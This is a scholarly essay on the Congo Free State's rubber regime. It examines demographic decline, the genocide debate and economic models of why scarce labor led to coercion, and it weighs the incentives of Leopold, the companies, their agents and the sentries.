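Romaniuk thinks a shortage of births mattered more than all of this. His survey found that about 40 to 50 percent of women aged 25 to 34 in the Equateur, Tshuapa and Uele districts had never borne a living child, compared with 5 to 9 percent in healthier districts. Doctors had long blamed gonorrhea and syphilis. Romaniuk believes that slave traders from Zanzibar and Sudan brought these infections from about 1860, before Leopold's rule, and that the movement of people under colonial rule then spread them further.

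He also calculated how such infertility would affect a population with a life expectancy of 25 years. The population would double in 46 years if 6 percent of women were childless, but halve in 35 years if half of them were. Venereal disease could therefore have emptied a district without any violence. But he held the death rate practically constant in all his scenarios, so they cannot show that few people died early.

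The ages of the childless women also suggest that infertility can explain less of the decline before 1908 than of later losses, such as the quarter of their people that Basankusu and neighboring Befale lost between 1926 and 1948. In Tshuapa, where Romaniuk includes Abir's old headquarters at Basankusu, 25 percent of women over 55 were childless, compared with 41 percent of women aged 30 to 34. The older group reached childbearing age around the time of the rubber regime, so infertility was already well above the 6 percent or less that Romaniuk considers normal, but it was still spreading.

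Infertility was also partly connected to the regime. Roes lists rape among the methods of terror its agents used, and sentries took village women as wives. Men who moved from post to post would have carried infections, though there is no way to tell how many women they infected.

Romaniuk makes two further arguments against blaming rubber. He notes that the Ubangi district produced rubber and still had a high birth rate in the 1950s. This is good evidence that collecting rubber did not by itself make people infertile, but it is weak evidence about deaths fifty years earlier. He also doubts that the state could have done so much damage, since only 958 Europeans were in the country in 1901 and the rubber concessions covered at most a quarter of it. This underrates the regime's reach, because African soldiers and sentries did most of the enforcing and the state also collected rubber on its own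 land. Romaniuk does accept that the reports of brutality are too numerous, and come from too many sides, to be denied.

### The dispute over the word genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing and certain other acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The number of victims is not part of the definition, though people often argue about the Congo as if it were. Hochschild says the Free State was not, strictly speaking, committing genocide, but he also compares the scale of death to the Holocaust, and people still make that comparison.

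Roes reports three objections to putting the Free State in the same history as twentieth-century genocides. No one planned a large-scale extermination, some of the violence had local African roots, and colonizers also believed they were bringing moral and material improvement. Only the lack of a plan bears directly on the legal definition of genocide. Some scholars use the word more broadly. The historian Mark Levene, for example, regards the absence of an intent to exterminate as a common feature of the colonial genocides of this period.

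Leopold's need for labor is strong evidence that he did not want to exterminate the Congolese. In this respect, the Free State behaved as the weak conclusion of the dependence argument predicts. But a ruler who needs a population as a whole can still destroy particular communities within it. Roes mentions the Ndekere, who remember the 1901 expeditions against them as a massacre that almost wiped them out. The state could do this and still have plenty of other villages to collect its rubber.

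The fiercest recent attack on Hochschild came from Bruce Gilley, an American political scientist known for defending colonialism. His 2023 essay in *The American Conservative*, "King Hochschild's Hoax", rejected the toll of 10 million and argued that Hochschild's book had inflated limited abuses into a mass killing. Gilley is right that the toll is unproven, but Stengers had made that point decades earlier. An unproven toll doesn't make the abuses a hoax, since Leopold's own Commission of Inquiry confirmed the hostage-taking and the flogging. Disease killed more people than bullets did, but that doesn't refute Hochschild, who, as Roes notes, discusses several causes of the decline and never claimed that violence alone was responsible.

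### Lasting damage at the concession borders

Lowes and Montero avoid the problem of the missing census by asking whether people are worse off today where the concessions used to be. Because the borders of Abir and Anversoise followed river basins, villages on either side were similar in terrain, rainfall, suitability for malaria, and what little is known about their earlier societies. If living conditions now change abruptly at the old border, the concession is a plausible reason.

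The economists used national household surveys from 2007 and 2014, covering about 4,300 people in 85 places within 100 kilometers of a concession border. People just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside (the average was 5.1) and were 15 percentage points less likely to be able to read. The economists put them at about 26 percent poorer on an index of household possessions, though an exact conversion from the logarithmic scale gives 23 percent. Women and children also ranked about 9 percentile points lower in height for their age, a common sign of poor nutrition in childhood.

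These estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for schooling of about 0.2 to 2.6 years, but the pattern holds up well. The surveys shift the recorded location of each place by up to 10 kilometers to protect privacy, so Lowes and Montero repeated the analysis without places within 10 kilometers of the border and found similar results. They also tested other river basins, most of which showed smaller differences. Within the concessions, people were worse off where posts had opened earlier or collected more rubber.

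Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in 2015 to find out why the damage lasted. They chose Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border. Colonial officials founded it in the 1920s, so nearly everyone's family had come from somewhere else, about half from villages inside the old concessions. Those villages were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief than villages outside them, and their chiefs took responsibility for fewer services, such as maintaining roads and settling disputes. Lowes and Montero connect this to the companies, which replaced or co-opted chiefs who resisted them.

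People from the concession villages also trusted others more, felt closer to them, and were more likely to say that income should be shared. The economists suggest that they had learned to rely on one another because their chiefs were no help. The experiments support this only in part. The two groups gave about the same amount of money to a stranger, but when participants could take money that a stranger had earned, those from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more. This could equally reflect a belief in sharing or less respect for other people's earnings.

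Lowes and Montero's comparison of villages inside and outside the concessions does not estimate how many people died. It also cannot separate the effect of the killing from that of the bad chiefs, because the concessions brought both. No records show how many people moved across the concession borders during the rubber years. If the most capable people left, the villages outside would look better off today because of their descendants, although Lowes and Montero calculate that very many would have had to leave to explain the whole gap. The villages outside had also lived under the Free State, with its soldiers and its levies of food and porters, so the comparison measures only the harm that the concessions added.

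### What the losses mean for the second premise

The second premise of the dependence argument was that violence reduces the labor available. This was true in the Congo if "labor available" means the number of people who could work. But a smaller group under threat can do more work than a larger group would do freely, as in the earlier example of the village of 100 men. In that example, coercion would yield less than free labor only if the village shrank below twenty men.

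Much of the loss also took years to reduce the workforce. A boy who would have been born in 1900 would not have been old enough to gather rubber until about 1915, and Abir and Anversoise left in 1906. Even the quicker losses were hard to trace to anyone's decision. An agent who shot a gatherer knew he had lost a worker, but if he kept a gatherer in the forest during the planting season and the man's family fell ill the next year, he could blame disease. Needing the villagers' labor gave him a reason not to kill them deliberately, but to keep them alive he would also have had to give them time to grow food and accept less rubber.

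## Why scarce labor led to coercion instead of better terms

Abir's agents could have paid the gatherers more instead of locking up their wives. A shortage of workers normally raises wages because employers have to outbid one another. The fourth premise of the dependence argument, that good treatment is the cheapest way to get work, relies on this. But workers gain from being scarce only if they can refuse an offer, and an employer with an army may find it cheaper to punish refusal than to offer better terms.

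### Free land and forced labor

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that slavery and serfdom exist only where land or other resources are free for anyone to use. The economist Evsey Domar revived this idea in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), and economists now call it the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis.

Domar starts with a country with unlimited, equally good land, where farming requires only labor. Suppose a family there can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm. No family will work for a landowner for less than that, and a family working his land also grows only 100 sacks, so he has nothing left for himself. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist at once, although any two can.

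A government that wants to support a landowning class can start by giving it the sole right to own land. This isn't enough if the peasants can still move, because landowners who are short of workers will compete for them and bid their income back up toward 100 sacks. If the government also forbids the peasants to move, this competition ends, and a landowner can take everything above what a family needs to survive. If a family needs 50 sacks a year, controlling it is worth the other 50 to him.

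Domar thought something like this had happened in Russia. Moscow needed a large army and paid its military servants in land. In the sixteenth century peasants began leaving for newly conquered country along the Volga, and landowners fought over those who stayed. By the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs. Two hundred years later, Russian novelists still measured a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

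On this account, scarcity makes workers more valuable, but the benefit may go to whoever controls them. Domar even expected forced labor to end more surely when workers became abundant, with slaves becoming free "provided they stay poor". Once the population has grown so much that a free laborer earns barely enough to eat, an employer saves almost nothing by owning him.

Free land doesn't lead to slavery by itself. Domar notes that the American North had plenty of land and became a region of family farms. Labor also became very scarce in England after the Black Death of 1348, yet serfdom did not return, and he admits that his hypothesis does little to explain why. The outcome depends on whether a government is willing and able to stop workers from leaving, which he takes as given rather than explains. In *Was Domar Right?*, the economists Klein and Ogilvie tested the hypothesis on Bohemia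 and found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom there, alongside politics.

The Free State had both a thin population and a government willing to use force. Roes notes that villagers who did not want to produce for the market could easily avoid it by living off their own farms or leaving. Leopold's land decrees left these alternatives mostly intact, because the state never managed to separate people from the land they farmed. Colonial officials blamed laziness for the shortage of willing workers and justified forced labor as a form of education. A simpler explanation is that villagers were better off staying at home than working for the pay offered.

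The strict version of Domar's model fits the Congo less well in another respect, because it predicts that an employer of free labor makes no profit. The companies' rubber profits were large enough to cover substantial wages. Roes also mentions a short boom in private rubber trading after Belgium freed the trade in 1910, which suggests that people would gather rubber for buyers who paid them. Leopold could probably have made money from paid labor, but forced labor was more profitable.

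### Two opposite effects of scarcity

The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modeled an employer who can afford to pay but can also use force. He decides how much to invest in what they call "guns", which include guards, threats against a worker's family and friendly courts. He also offers the worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The model uses these symbols:

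- *ū* is the worker's outside option.
- *g* is the amount of guns. A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*.
- *a* is the worker's effort, between 0 and 1, and also the probability that his work succeeds.
- *x* is what he produces if it succeeds, and *P* is the price of the product.
- *η* measures how expensive coercion is. Guns cost *ηχ*(*g*), where *χ* rises more and more steeply.

The worker accepts any terms that are worth at least *ū* − *g* to him, so each extra unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage by one unit. He pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so an extra unit saves him *a* on average. He therefore adds guns until the next unit would cost as much as it saves:

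*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*.

If *χ*(*g*) is *g*²/2, for example, this becomes *g* = *a*/*η*. An employer who wants twice as much effort then uses twice as many guns. If coercion becomes half as expensive, he also uses at least twice as many.

When labor is scarce, employers produce less in total, so the price *P* rises. Each worker's effort is then worth more, and employers use more force to get it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labor demand effect. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn from employers who don't use force, which improves their outside option, *ū*. In the model, a better outside option leads an employer to use less force, because workers who can demand more are more expensive to motivate. He settles for less effort and so pays wages less often, which means he gains less from using force to cut them.

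Coercion rises and falls with the gap between the value of a worker's output, *Px*, and what he could get elsewhere, and scarcity can widen or narrow that gap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why falling populations had opposite results in western and eastern Europe. In the west, peasants could leave for the towns, and serfdom declined. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns and sold its crops to eager western buyers, and serfdom there grew harsher.

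This complicates the claim that scarce labor caused the coercion in the Congo. Rubber traded on a world market, and a shortage of gatherers in the Abir concession could hardly have changed the price. In the model, when the price is fixed, scarcity affects coercion only by improving workers' outside options, so it should have reduced coercion. The tire boom better explains the increase in coercion, since it raised the price of rubber regardless of the Congo's labor supply. Using force also involved little risk or expense, because the courts rarely punished it and the villagers had to support the sentries at their own expense.

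A higher price for the product normally helps workers, because employers compete harder for them. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, it makes coerced workers worse off, because their employer uses more guns. The workers also lose more than the employer gains, since he has to spend money on guns to take it from them.

The model can also explain why people who had worked hard were punished. The employer sees only the output, so he punishes bad luck as well as idleness. Abir's agents could not watch men in the forest, and a man who searched for ten days but found only poor vines brought back no more rubber than one who had hardly tried.

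But in this model, guns make workers poorer and more miserable without killing any of them, so we can't use it to find the point at which an employer has killed so many that coercion is no longer profitable.

### Whether fear could make people gather rubber

Coercion is cheap only if frightened people do the work adequately. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economist Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Pain and the threat of it can make people exert themselves, but rewards are better at making them careful. He argues partly from psychology that anger and anxiety can help with physical exertion but interfere with tasks that need thought. One of his sources estimates that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training.

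Employers seem to have used force for some kinds of work and not others. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. After slavery ended in the American South, turpentine farms, where workers collected resin from pine trees, were the last employers outside the prisons to use pain to make people work.

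Careless or resentful workers can also destroy an employer's property. Fenoaltea's figures for a Roman vineyard imply that it cost about five times as much to plant the vines one slave could tend as to buy the slave. For the American South, he estimates that the property a slave could easily damage was worth only about a quarter as much as the slave. A Roman vineyard owner therefore had much more reason than a Southern slaveholder to keep his workers content.

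Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. If a coerced worker becomes more productive, his employer has more reason to coerce him, so he avoids learning skills useful only in that job. He may even want to sabotage the employer's equipment.

Gathering wild rubber mostly took effort. The men walked long distances, searched for vines and brought back rubber that an agent could weigh. The work required few skills that they might withhold under coercion, and an angry gatherer had little company property to damage.

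Tapping a vine without killing it required care. An agent could see how much rubber a man brought in, but not how he had cut the vine. A man who was short of his quota had good reason to take all the rubber he could find. Fear was therefore an effective way to get rubber each fortnight, but it was poorly suited to preserving the vines.

### Paying ten or threatening for three

Suppose a man can gather rubber worth 40 francs to the company in a fortnight, and would do so willingly for 10 francs. The company can get the same rubber by threatening his family, which costs it 3 francs.

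If the company pays him, it makes 40 − 10 = 30 francs. If it threatens his family, it makes 40 − 3 = 37. Both methods are profitable, but a manager who cares only about money will choose the threat. Suppose the price of rubber rises tenfold, so that the man's work is worth 400 francs. The company needs him far more than before, but it still makes 7 francs more by threatening him (397 instead of 390). Its need for his work gives it a reason to get that work, but its choice of method depends on the difference in cost.

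Several changes would make payment the better choice:

- **The man accepts less.** If land were scarce and he had to work for someone to eat, he might accept 2 francs, which is cheaper than the threat. This is Domar's route to freedom through poverty.
- **The threat costs more.** If his village had rifles or a court would jail the sentry, the threat might cost 12 francs.
- **Frightened people work badly.** If the threatened man gathered only 32 francs' worth, the company would make 29 francs by threatening him and 30 by paying. Domar applies the same test to a slave owner, who gains from freeing his slaves only if the extra value of free work exceeds the extra cost of wages.
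- **The threat destroys future labor.** Suppose each fortnight of threats brings a 1 percent chance that the man dies or flees for good, and his future work is worth 800 francs to the company. This adds an expected loss of 8 francs, so the threat really costs 11.

Dependence can protect the worker only in the last case. The more his future work is worth, the more the company loses by driving him away or killing him. But if his future work were worth only 200 francs, the expected loss would be 2 francs and the threat would still be cheaper. The potential loss protects him only if the person making the threat takes it into account.

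In practice Abir combined pay with punishment, roughly as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model but with a very low wage.

Even a state too weak to supervise people's work can be strong enough to terrorize them. Bruce Gilley, whom the blog Isegoria quotes at length, says that the Free State had about 1,500 administrative officers and 19,000 police and soldiers at its peak, and argues that it had virtually no control over most of its territory. Roes argues that it used hostages, raids and sentries because these were among the few methods that worked when nobody could watch production directly. Supervising thousands of men in the forest would have taken far more staff than holding their wives hostage.

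The difference in cost can't explain all the violence. Roes notes that the forced cotton growing of the later Belgian period was just as coercive but did not involve the same culture of violence. An employer has a reason to threaten people if threats are cheaper than better terms, but he gains nothing by killing more of them than he needs to make the threat believable.

### Why the villagers could not bargain

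Unlike most strikers, the villagers did not need their employer's pay to eat. If a whole district had stopped work, it could in principle have lived off its fields while the company ran out of rubber. The regime's need for labor would then have given the villagers bargaining power. But they had to refuse together and survive the punishment, and the regime made both very difficult.

Suppose a concession has 100 villages, and the army can attack five of them in a month. If a single village refuses to deliver rubber, the army will certainly attack it. If all 100 refuse together, each has only a 5 percent chance of being attacked that month, and the company gets no rubber. Every village might prefer a general refusal to another year of quotas, but none wants to go first, because it would face the whole army alone if the others didn't join.

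Decades of slave raiding and war had left villages in much of the Congo basin with little reason to trust one another, and Leopold's officers exploited these divisions. Roes describes how powerful leaders protected their own people by shifting the state's demands for labor and produce onto weaker neighbors. If one village refused, its neighbors might therefore gain from its defeat. Chiefs were the obvious organizers of a joint refusal, but Lowes and Montero report that the companies killed chiefs who would not support the rubber regime and replaced them with outsiders.

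The regime also had much better weapons than the villagers, and its steamers could bring in troops quickly. Harms, quoted by Roes, wrote that Abir apparently had little difficulty containing resistance during its first ten years. When the army burned a village's crops, it destroyed the food the villagers needed to hold out.

Many people resisted anyway. They killed state and company agents, and some districts revolted openly. The most dangerous challenge came from the state's own African soldiers, who mutinied several times. Roes writes that mutinies and successful armed resistance kept sizeable regions out of the state's control. The soldiers had rifles and were already organized into units, so they could act together as villagers could not. This suggests that the gatherers were weak mainly because they lacked arms and organization, since the regime needed their work at least as much as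 the soldiers'.

People could refuse to work by fleeing, without anyone else's help, but they often had nowhere safe to go. Gilley cites the memoirs of George Bricusse, a Free State soldier, about people who sabotaged rubber stations and then escaped to the French Congo. But France had adopted Leopold's concession system there.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model includes this problem. If *γ* is the chance that a worker who escapes ends up with another coercive employer, his outside option is

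*ū* = *ũ* − [*γ*/(1 − *γ*)]*G*,

where *ũ* is what a free employer would pay him and *G* is the average level of coercion. If half of those who escape fall into the hands of another coercive employer, the outside option falls by *G*. If nine out of ten do, it falls by 9*G*. Coercion in one territory thus makes it easier to coerce people in the next, because it leaves them with fewer places to run to.

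Some villagers cut down the rubber vines. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's point about sabotage, since the company had no reason to stay in a forest without rubber. But cutting vines was a way to drive the company out rather than to get better terms, and it provoked extreme threats. After Jules Jacques, the commissioner of the Lake Leopold II district, learned that people from Inongo had cut vines at Ibali, he told the head of a post in a letter quoted by Roes that they must beat these people into "absolute submission or complete extinction". If they cut one more vine, he wrote, "I will exterminate them to the last man".

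Jacques's threat against the people of Inongo could have been rational because he had a whole district to draw on for labor, and destroying one community might have frightened many others into leaving their vines alone. The more he depended on the district's rubber, the more he stood to gain by making an example of one community. Roes presents the letter as an extreme case, and it does not prove that Jacques carried out the threat. Still, the letter shows that a senior official who depended on Congolese labor was willing to threaten a whole community with death to protect the rubber supply.

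Congolese people probably had more influence as witnesses than as workers. They testified in large numbers to missionaries, judges and the Commission of Inquiry, and Roes credits them with an important part in the campaign that ended Leopold's rule. Their testimony mattered because it reached people in Britain and Belgium whom Leopold could not coerce.

### Needing people's work and needing their support

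Leopold could lose the Congo if Belgian politicians turned against him, but not because Congolese villagers hated him. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita bases a general explanation of Leopold's conduct on this kind of difference.

Bueno de Mesquita assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. To do so, they need the support of a group he calls the winning coalition, drawn from the selectorate, which is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the coalition. In a popular version of the argument, he says that what matters is "how many people a leader has to keep happy". A ruler with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards such as money and jobs. A ruler with a large coalition would find private rewards too expensive, so he provides things that benefit nearly everyone, such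 as security and sound economic policy.

Leopold is an attractive test case because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he inherited a constitution and an elected parliament. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with supporting workers' right to strike in 1873, a large program of public works in 1886, and an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve. In the Congo he needed only a few officials, company men and soldiers, and he rewarded them while investing almost nothing in the welfare of the people. His character was the same in both places, so Bueno de Mesquita concludes that institutions explain why he ruled them so differently.

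Racism is an alternative explanation, and Bueno de Mesquita tries to test it by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965 and ruled for thirty-two years. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole on a huge scale and killed many of his subjects. His rule shows that a ruler of the Congo could be brutal and corrupt without being a European racist, but racism may still have mattered under Leopold, whose officials used ideas about inferior races to justify forced labor. The theory also predicts that rulers will narrow their coalitions when they have natural resources they can exploit without taxing labor much more heavily. This fits Mobutu, who had copper and foreign aid, better than it fits Leopold, who could not get rubber without demanding enormous amounts of labor.

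The Belgian half of the comparison has problems too. At the start of Leopold's reign, only 137,000 people could vote, about 2 percent of a population of nearly six million, so most of the workers who gained from the reforms of 1873 and 1889 had no vote. Fear of unrest may explain those reforms better than the need to win elections. Bueno de Mesquita also lists compulsory primary education among the king's achievements, but Belgium introduced it only in 1914, after Leopold's death.

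Companies also abused colonial workers under forms of government other than Leopold's personal rule. Lowes and Montero point out that all the major colonial powers granted concessions, including Britain and France, whose governments answered to elected parliaments. Bueno de Mesquita replies that those parliaments restrained their colonists at least modestly and that atrocities elsewhere in Africa did not reach the Congo's level. He also considers Belgian rule after the 1908 annexation a significant improvement on Leopold's. But Roes finds little evidence that annexation was a turning point in practice. The Belgian parliament gained control and passed real legal reforms, yet forced rubber collection continued in Kasai and Lomami. Belgium's government depended on a larger coalition than Leopold had, but that coalition did not include the Congolese, so it protected them only as far as Belgian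 voters and politicians cared about them.

Comparing different people inside the Free State avoids some of these difficulties, because they all lived under the same king. The state needed villagers for their work, but it needed certain African rulers as allies because it could not control their regions without them. According to Roes, one of these rulers, the Songye chief Lumpungu, kept considerable power and autonomy under the colonial system. Such men could negotiate because they had armed followers and could change sides. But their position was safe only while the state needed them. The state's alliances with Tippu Tip, a powerful trader from Zanzibar, and the warlord Ngongo Lutete turned into conflict when the balance of power shifted.

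## Who ordered the violence and who bore its cost

Leopold never set foot in the Congo, so other people decided whom to flog, imprison or shoot. The third premise of the dependence argument requires that whoever makes these decisions also bears the loss when a worker dies. Demands for rubber passed from the king through officials in Brussels and Boma to district commissioners, post agents and armed sentries. All of them gained from more rubber, but few lost much when a villager died.

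### How a demand for revenue reached the village

In *Le Gouvernement bicéphale de l’état indépendant du Congo et le red rubber*, Plasman calls the Free State's government two-headed. Leopold and a small staff in Brussels made the laws, and a governor-general at Boma carried them out through district commissioners and the heads of posts.

The British campaigner E. D. Morel, who helped found the Congo Reform Association, printed some of the letters that passed down this chain in *King Leopold's Rule in Africa* (1904). In one of them, Félix Fuchs, the acting governor-general, told the commander of the Rubi-Uele zone that he hoped the zone would yield as much as possible. The commander, Verstraeten, then wrote to the heads of his posts that from January 1, 1899, they had to supply 4,000 kilograms of rubber a month, and that they had two months to "work" their populations.

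Neither letter explains how the posts should get the rubber or mentions how many people lived there. At Abir's quota of 4 kilograms a fortnight, about 500 men would be needed to supply 4,000 kilograms a month. If 50 of them died and the target stayed the same, the other 450 would each owe almost 9 kilograms a month instead of 8. The post would lose no rubber as long as it could force the survivors to make up the difference. Morel wrote that demands commonly stayed level or even rose as the population fell.

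Governor-General Wahis sent a similar message to all his district commissioners. He complained that dirty and badly packed rubber was losing up to half its value and that prices had fallen on every market. He therefore told the commissioners to keep increasing production. Casement remarked that these instructions would be excellent from the head of a trading house, but showed a limited idea of public duty in a governor. Wahis had revenue to raise, so he needed more rubber when prices fell. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, a lower price makes coercion less worthwhile for a profit-maximizing employer.

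These letters contain no orders to kill anyone, and Roes thinks that Brussels usually neither planned nor directed the brutality. But he notes in a footnote that in at least some cases a vice-governor-general or a district commissioner did order extreme violence. He also writes that Leopold personally put relentless pressure on his subordinates to increase production. That pressure made massacres more likely, even without an order from the king.

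### What each participant gained and lost

| Participant | Gain from more rubber | Loss when a villager died |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold and the state | Rubber sales, plus about half the profits of Abir and Anversoise | Some future rubber, out of a very large total |
| Other company shareholders | Dividends | Future rubber from one concession |
| Officials in Brussels, Boma and the districts | Approval and promotion | Little, unless deliveries fell |
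| Post agents | Commission and promotion | The rubber he would have brought in before the agent went home |
| Sentries | A position that gave them food, wives and power | Almost nothing |
| Allied chiefs | The state's favor | A follower, if he was one of their own people |

Sources differ on how much of the companies the state owned. Lowes and Montero call Leopold the majority stakeholder in Abir and Anversoise, while Roes says only that the state kept a large financial interest. The usual figure is half. After Abir reorganized in 1898, the state held 1,000 of its 2,000 shares. Leopold may have controlled a majority through friendly shareholders, but the state itself was entitled to about half of any dividend. Only the state and the shareholders had a long-term stake in the concessions, and they were the furthest from the villages.

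The European agents had far more control over what happened to villagers. They usually signed on for three years. According to Arthur Conan Doyle, their basic wage was only 150 to 300 francs a month, plus a commission or bonus on the rubber they collected. Roes adds that promotion, official approval and even the timely arrival of supplies could depend entirely on how much revenue an agent brought in. An agent who spared his villages and delivered less could therefore end up short of food as well as money.

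The state paid its agents a commission on ivory that rose when they paid Africans less for it. Hochschild reports that an agent who bought ivory at 8 francs a kilo received 6 percent of its much higher price in Europe, while one who bought it at 4 francs received 10 percent. If the ivory sold for 20 francs a kilo in Europe, the agent would earn 1.20 francs a kilo after buying at 8 francs and 2 francs after buying at 4. The scheme gave agents, who had guns, a reason to threaten sellers into accepting less.

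Many contemporaries blamed the agents' bad character, and the state did recruit badly. Because mortality was high and pay was poor, it hired untrained young men and kept some it knew were unfit. But Michell, a British vice-consul quoted in *The Founding of the Congo Independent State*, described the agents in 1906 as able, willing and intelligent men with far too much to do. One agent might have to build houses and roads, collect rubber, find food, and act as policeman and judge. No independent official was there to object when he arrested a villager over missing rubber.

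Sentries had even less reason to preserve the workforce, since they lived off the villages for as long as the company kept them there. Roes suggests that some were local men who had to either join the sentries or become their victims. Allied chiefs lost something when their own followers died, but the powerful ones could pass the state's demands on to weaker neighbors, as the last section described.

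### Why needing everyone protected no one in particular

Even an owner who bears the whole loss may gain from killing a worker. Suppose a village has 100 men who each bring in 100 kilograms of rubber a year, for a total of 10,000. The company shoots one man for falling short, and the other 99 are frightened enough to bring in 102 kilograms each. The village now supplies 10,098 kilograms a year, 98 more than before the killing.

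In a group of *N* equally productive workers, the survivors make up for one death if each of them increases his output by a fraction

1 / (*N* − 1).

If one of two men dies, the survivor has to do 100 percent more work to keep output the same. In a group of 100, each survivor has to do about 1 percent more, and in a group of 1,000, about 0.1 percent more. A company with only two gatherers would therefore have good reason to be careful with both, but a company with thousands can depend completely on their labor while hardly needing any one of them.

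This reasoning has limits, because the shooting backfires if it makes a second man run away, and a company that keeps shooting workers will run out of them. These limits give the company reason to use violence sparingly, but they don't protect the first man it shoots.

The agent's position makes things worse because he bears only part of the loss. Suppose he can set a village's quota at a moderate 100 kilograms a year or a harsh 150. The moderate quota keeps the number of men steady, while under the harsh one the village loses a tenth of its remaining men each year through death and flight. Each agent stays for three years, but the company's concession lasts for thirty, as Abir's did.

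| Rubber collected | Moderate quota | Harsh quota |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, years 1–3 | 30,000 kg | 40,650 kg |
| Second agent, years 4–6 | 30,000 kg | 29,634 kg |
| Company, all 30 years | 300,000 kg | 143,641 kg |

The first agent collects 10,650 kilograms more by being harsh. If his commission is 10 centimes a kilo, he earns an extra 1,065 francs from this one village, about seven months' pay at the lowest wage Doyle gives. The company loses more than half the rubber it could have had over thirty years, though an investor who wanted quick returns would care less about the later years.

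The second agent inherits 73 men instead of 100 but faces the same choice. Over his three years, he will collect about 21,900 kilograms if he lowers the quota to 100 kilograms, compared with 29,634 if he leaves it where it is. So he leaves it, as does the agent after him, and the village can be ruined without any of them being unusually cruel or stupid.

An owner could try to solve this by changing how he pays, for example by holding back part of each agent's commission until the next agent had counted the men. But this requires trustworthy counts and someone to check them, and the Free State had neither. The rubber that arrived at the river was easier to measure, so the state and the companies rewarded that.

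### Where the money went

Leopold could have afforded more supervision once the rubber money came in. The official budgets are a poor guide to how much he had, because the state published only advance estimates, including the figure of about 26 million francs for revenue in 1900. Morel compared these estimates with the proceeds from selling the state's rubber and ivory, which it collected as taxes in kind, in Antwerp. From 1895 through 1900, the budgets predicted about 33 million francs from these taxes, but the sales brought in about 63 million.

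The budget for 1899 predicted a surplus of 293,535 francs, and Morel's sales figures raise that to 9.4 million. For 1900, they turn a predicted deficit of about 1.5 million into a surplus of 3 million. But Morel could not check how much the state actually spent. If it spent more than it had planned, or if the Antwerp figures left out the cost of shipping and selling the rubber, the real surpluses were smaller.

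A surplus of 9.4 million francs was large for this administration. It would have covered the basic pay of about 2,600 Europeans at 3,600 francs a year, the top of Doyle's range, while Gilley puts the state's administrative officers at about 1,500 at its peak. Recruits were hard to find, and more agents on the same commissions would not have helped, but half the surplus could have paid for many judges and inspectors. Roes writes that Leopold kept the administration short of money even after the state's finances improved around 1895, because he reserved large sums for his imperial projects and his own glory.

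Some of the money went to the crown domain, which paid for King Leopold's public buildings in Belgium. Morel reports that many members of the Belgian parliament had never heard of the domain before a debate in July 1903. Two members of the king's court and Hubert Droogmans, the Free State's finance minister, managed its revenue for him.

Leopold also invested in China. According to Morel, he tried to raise 55 million francs for his commitments there through a loan in February 1904, but failed. He did get 10 million francs from the fund for repaying an earlier Congo loan. Two of the fund's three committee members objected to putting the money into one of his Chinese companies, but the committee grew to six members and the investment went ahead. Morel was Leopold's fiercest critic, though he took much of this from the published proceedings of the Belgian parliament.

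Estimates of how much Leopold took out of the Congo are rough. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State* cites an estimate of at least $20 million, or about 100 million francs at the time. *Europe and Africa* relates that when Belgium prepared to take over the colony in 1908, the king asked for another $30 million for public works in Belgium and the Congo before he would give up the crown domain. The economist Jean-Philippe Peemans, whom Roes cites, warns against making too much of these transfers, which he considers unusual but fairly modest. Where the money went matters more here than how much there was, because spending it on buildings in Brussels did nothing to restrain agents on the Lopori.

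### What the center knew, and what it did

Leopold had reason to restrain his agents, because complaints about their conduct reached him early. In 1890, George Washington Williams, an African American historian, published an open letter to the king about abuses in the Congo. Morel dates the British campaign from September 1896, when the Aborigines Protection Society, a humanitarian group tired of complaining to Brussels, appealed to the British government. Missionaries and travelers published their own accounts in the following years.

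Leopold first responded by appointing the Commission for the Protection of the Natives in 1896. Hochschild points out that its members were missionaries, few of whom worked near the rubber districts, and that it hardly ever met. It had little chance of finding out about abuses and no power to stop them.

Pressure on the Free State increased in 1903. On May 20 the House of Commons agreed, without dissent, to ask the British government to take up the matter with the other powers. Earlier that year Lord Cromer, Britain's chief representative in Egypt, had visited two of the Free State's stations on the upper Nile. His letter, printed in *Accounts and Papers*, describes a government run on almost entirely commercial principles, which he considered "somewhat short-sighted". He had seen only a small part of the country, but he objected on business as well as humanitarian grounds.

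The Free State limited forced labor to 40 hours a month in November 1903, and it banned the most brutal punishments and regulated others. In December its chief judge, Baron Nisco, the acting president of the appeal court at Boma, noted that the violence Europeans routinely inflicted on Africans had no legal basis. He thought the state had to tolerate it anyway, because the law gave Europeans too few means of imposing their will. A few months later Leopold appointed Nisco to the Commission of Inquiry.

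In February 1904 the governor-general ordered that revenue keep rising, which took away much of the reform's meaning. The order originated in Brussels. Droogmans, one of the men who managed the crown domain's money for the king, had made the same demand in a letter to the governor-general on January 27. Brussels could evidently influence what happened in the districts, at least when it wanted more rubber.

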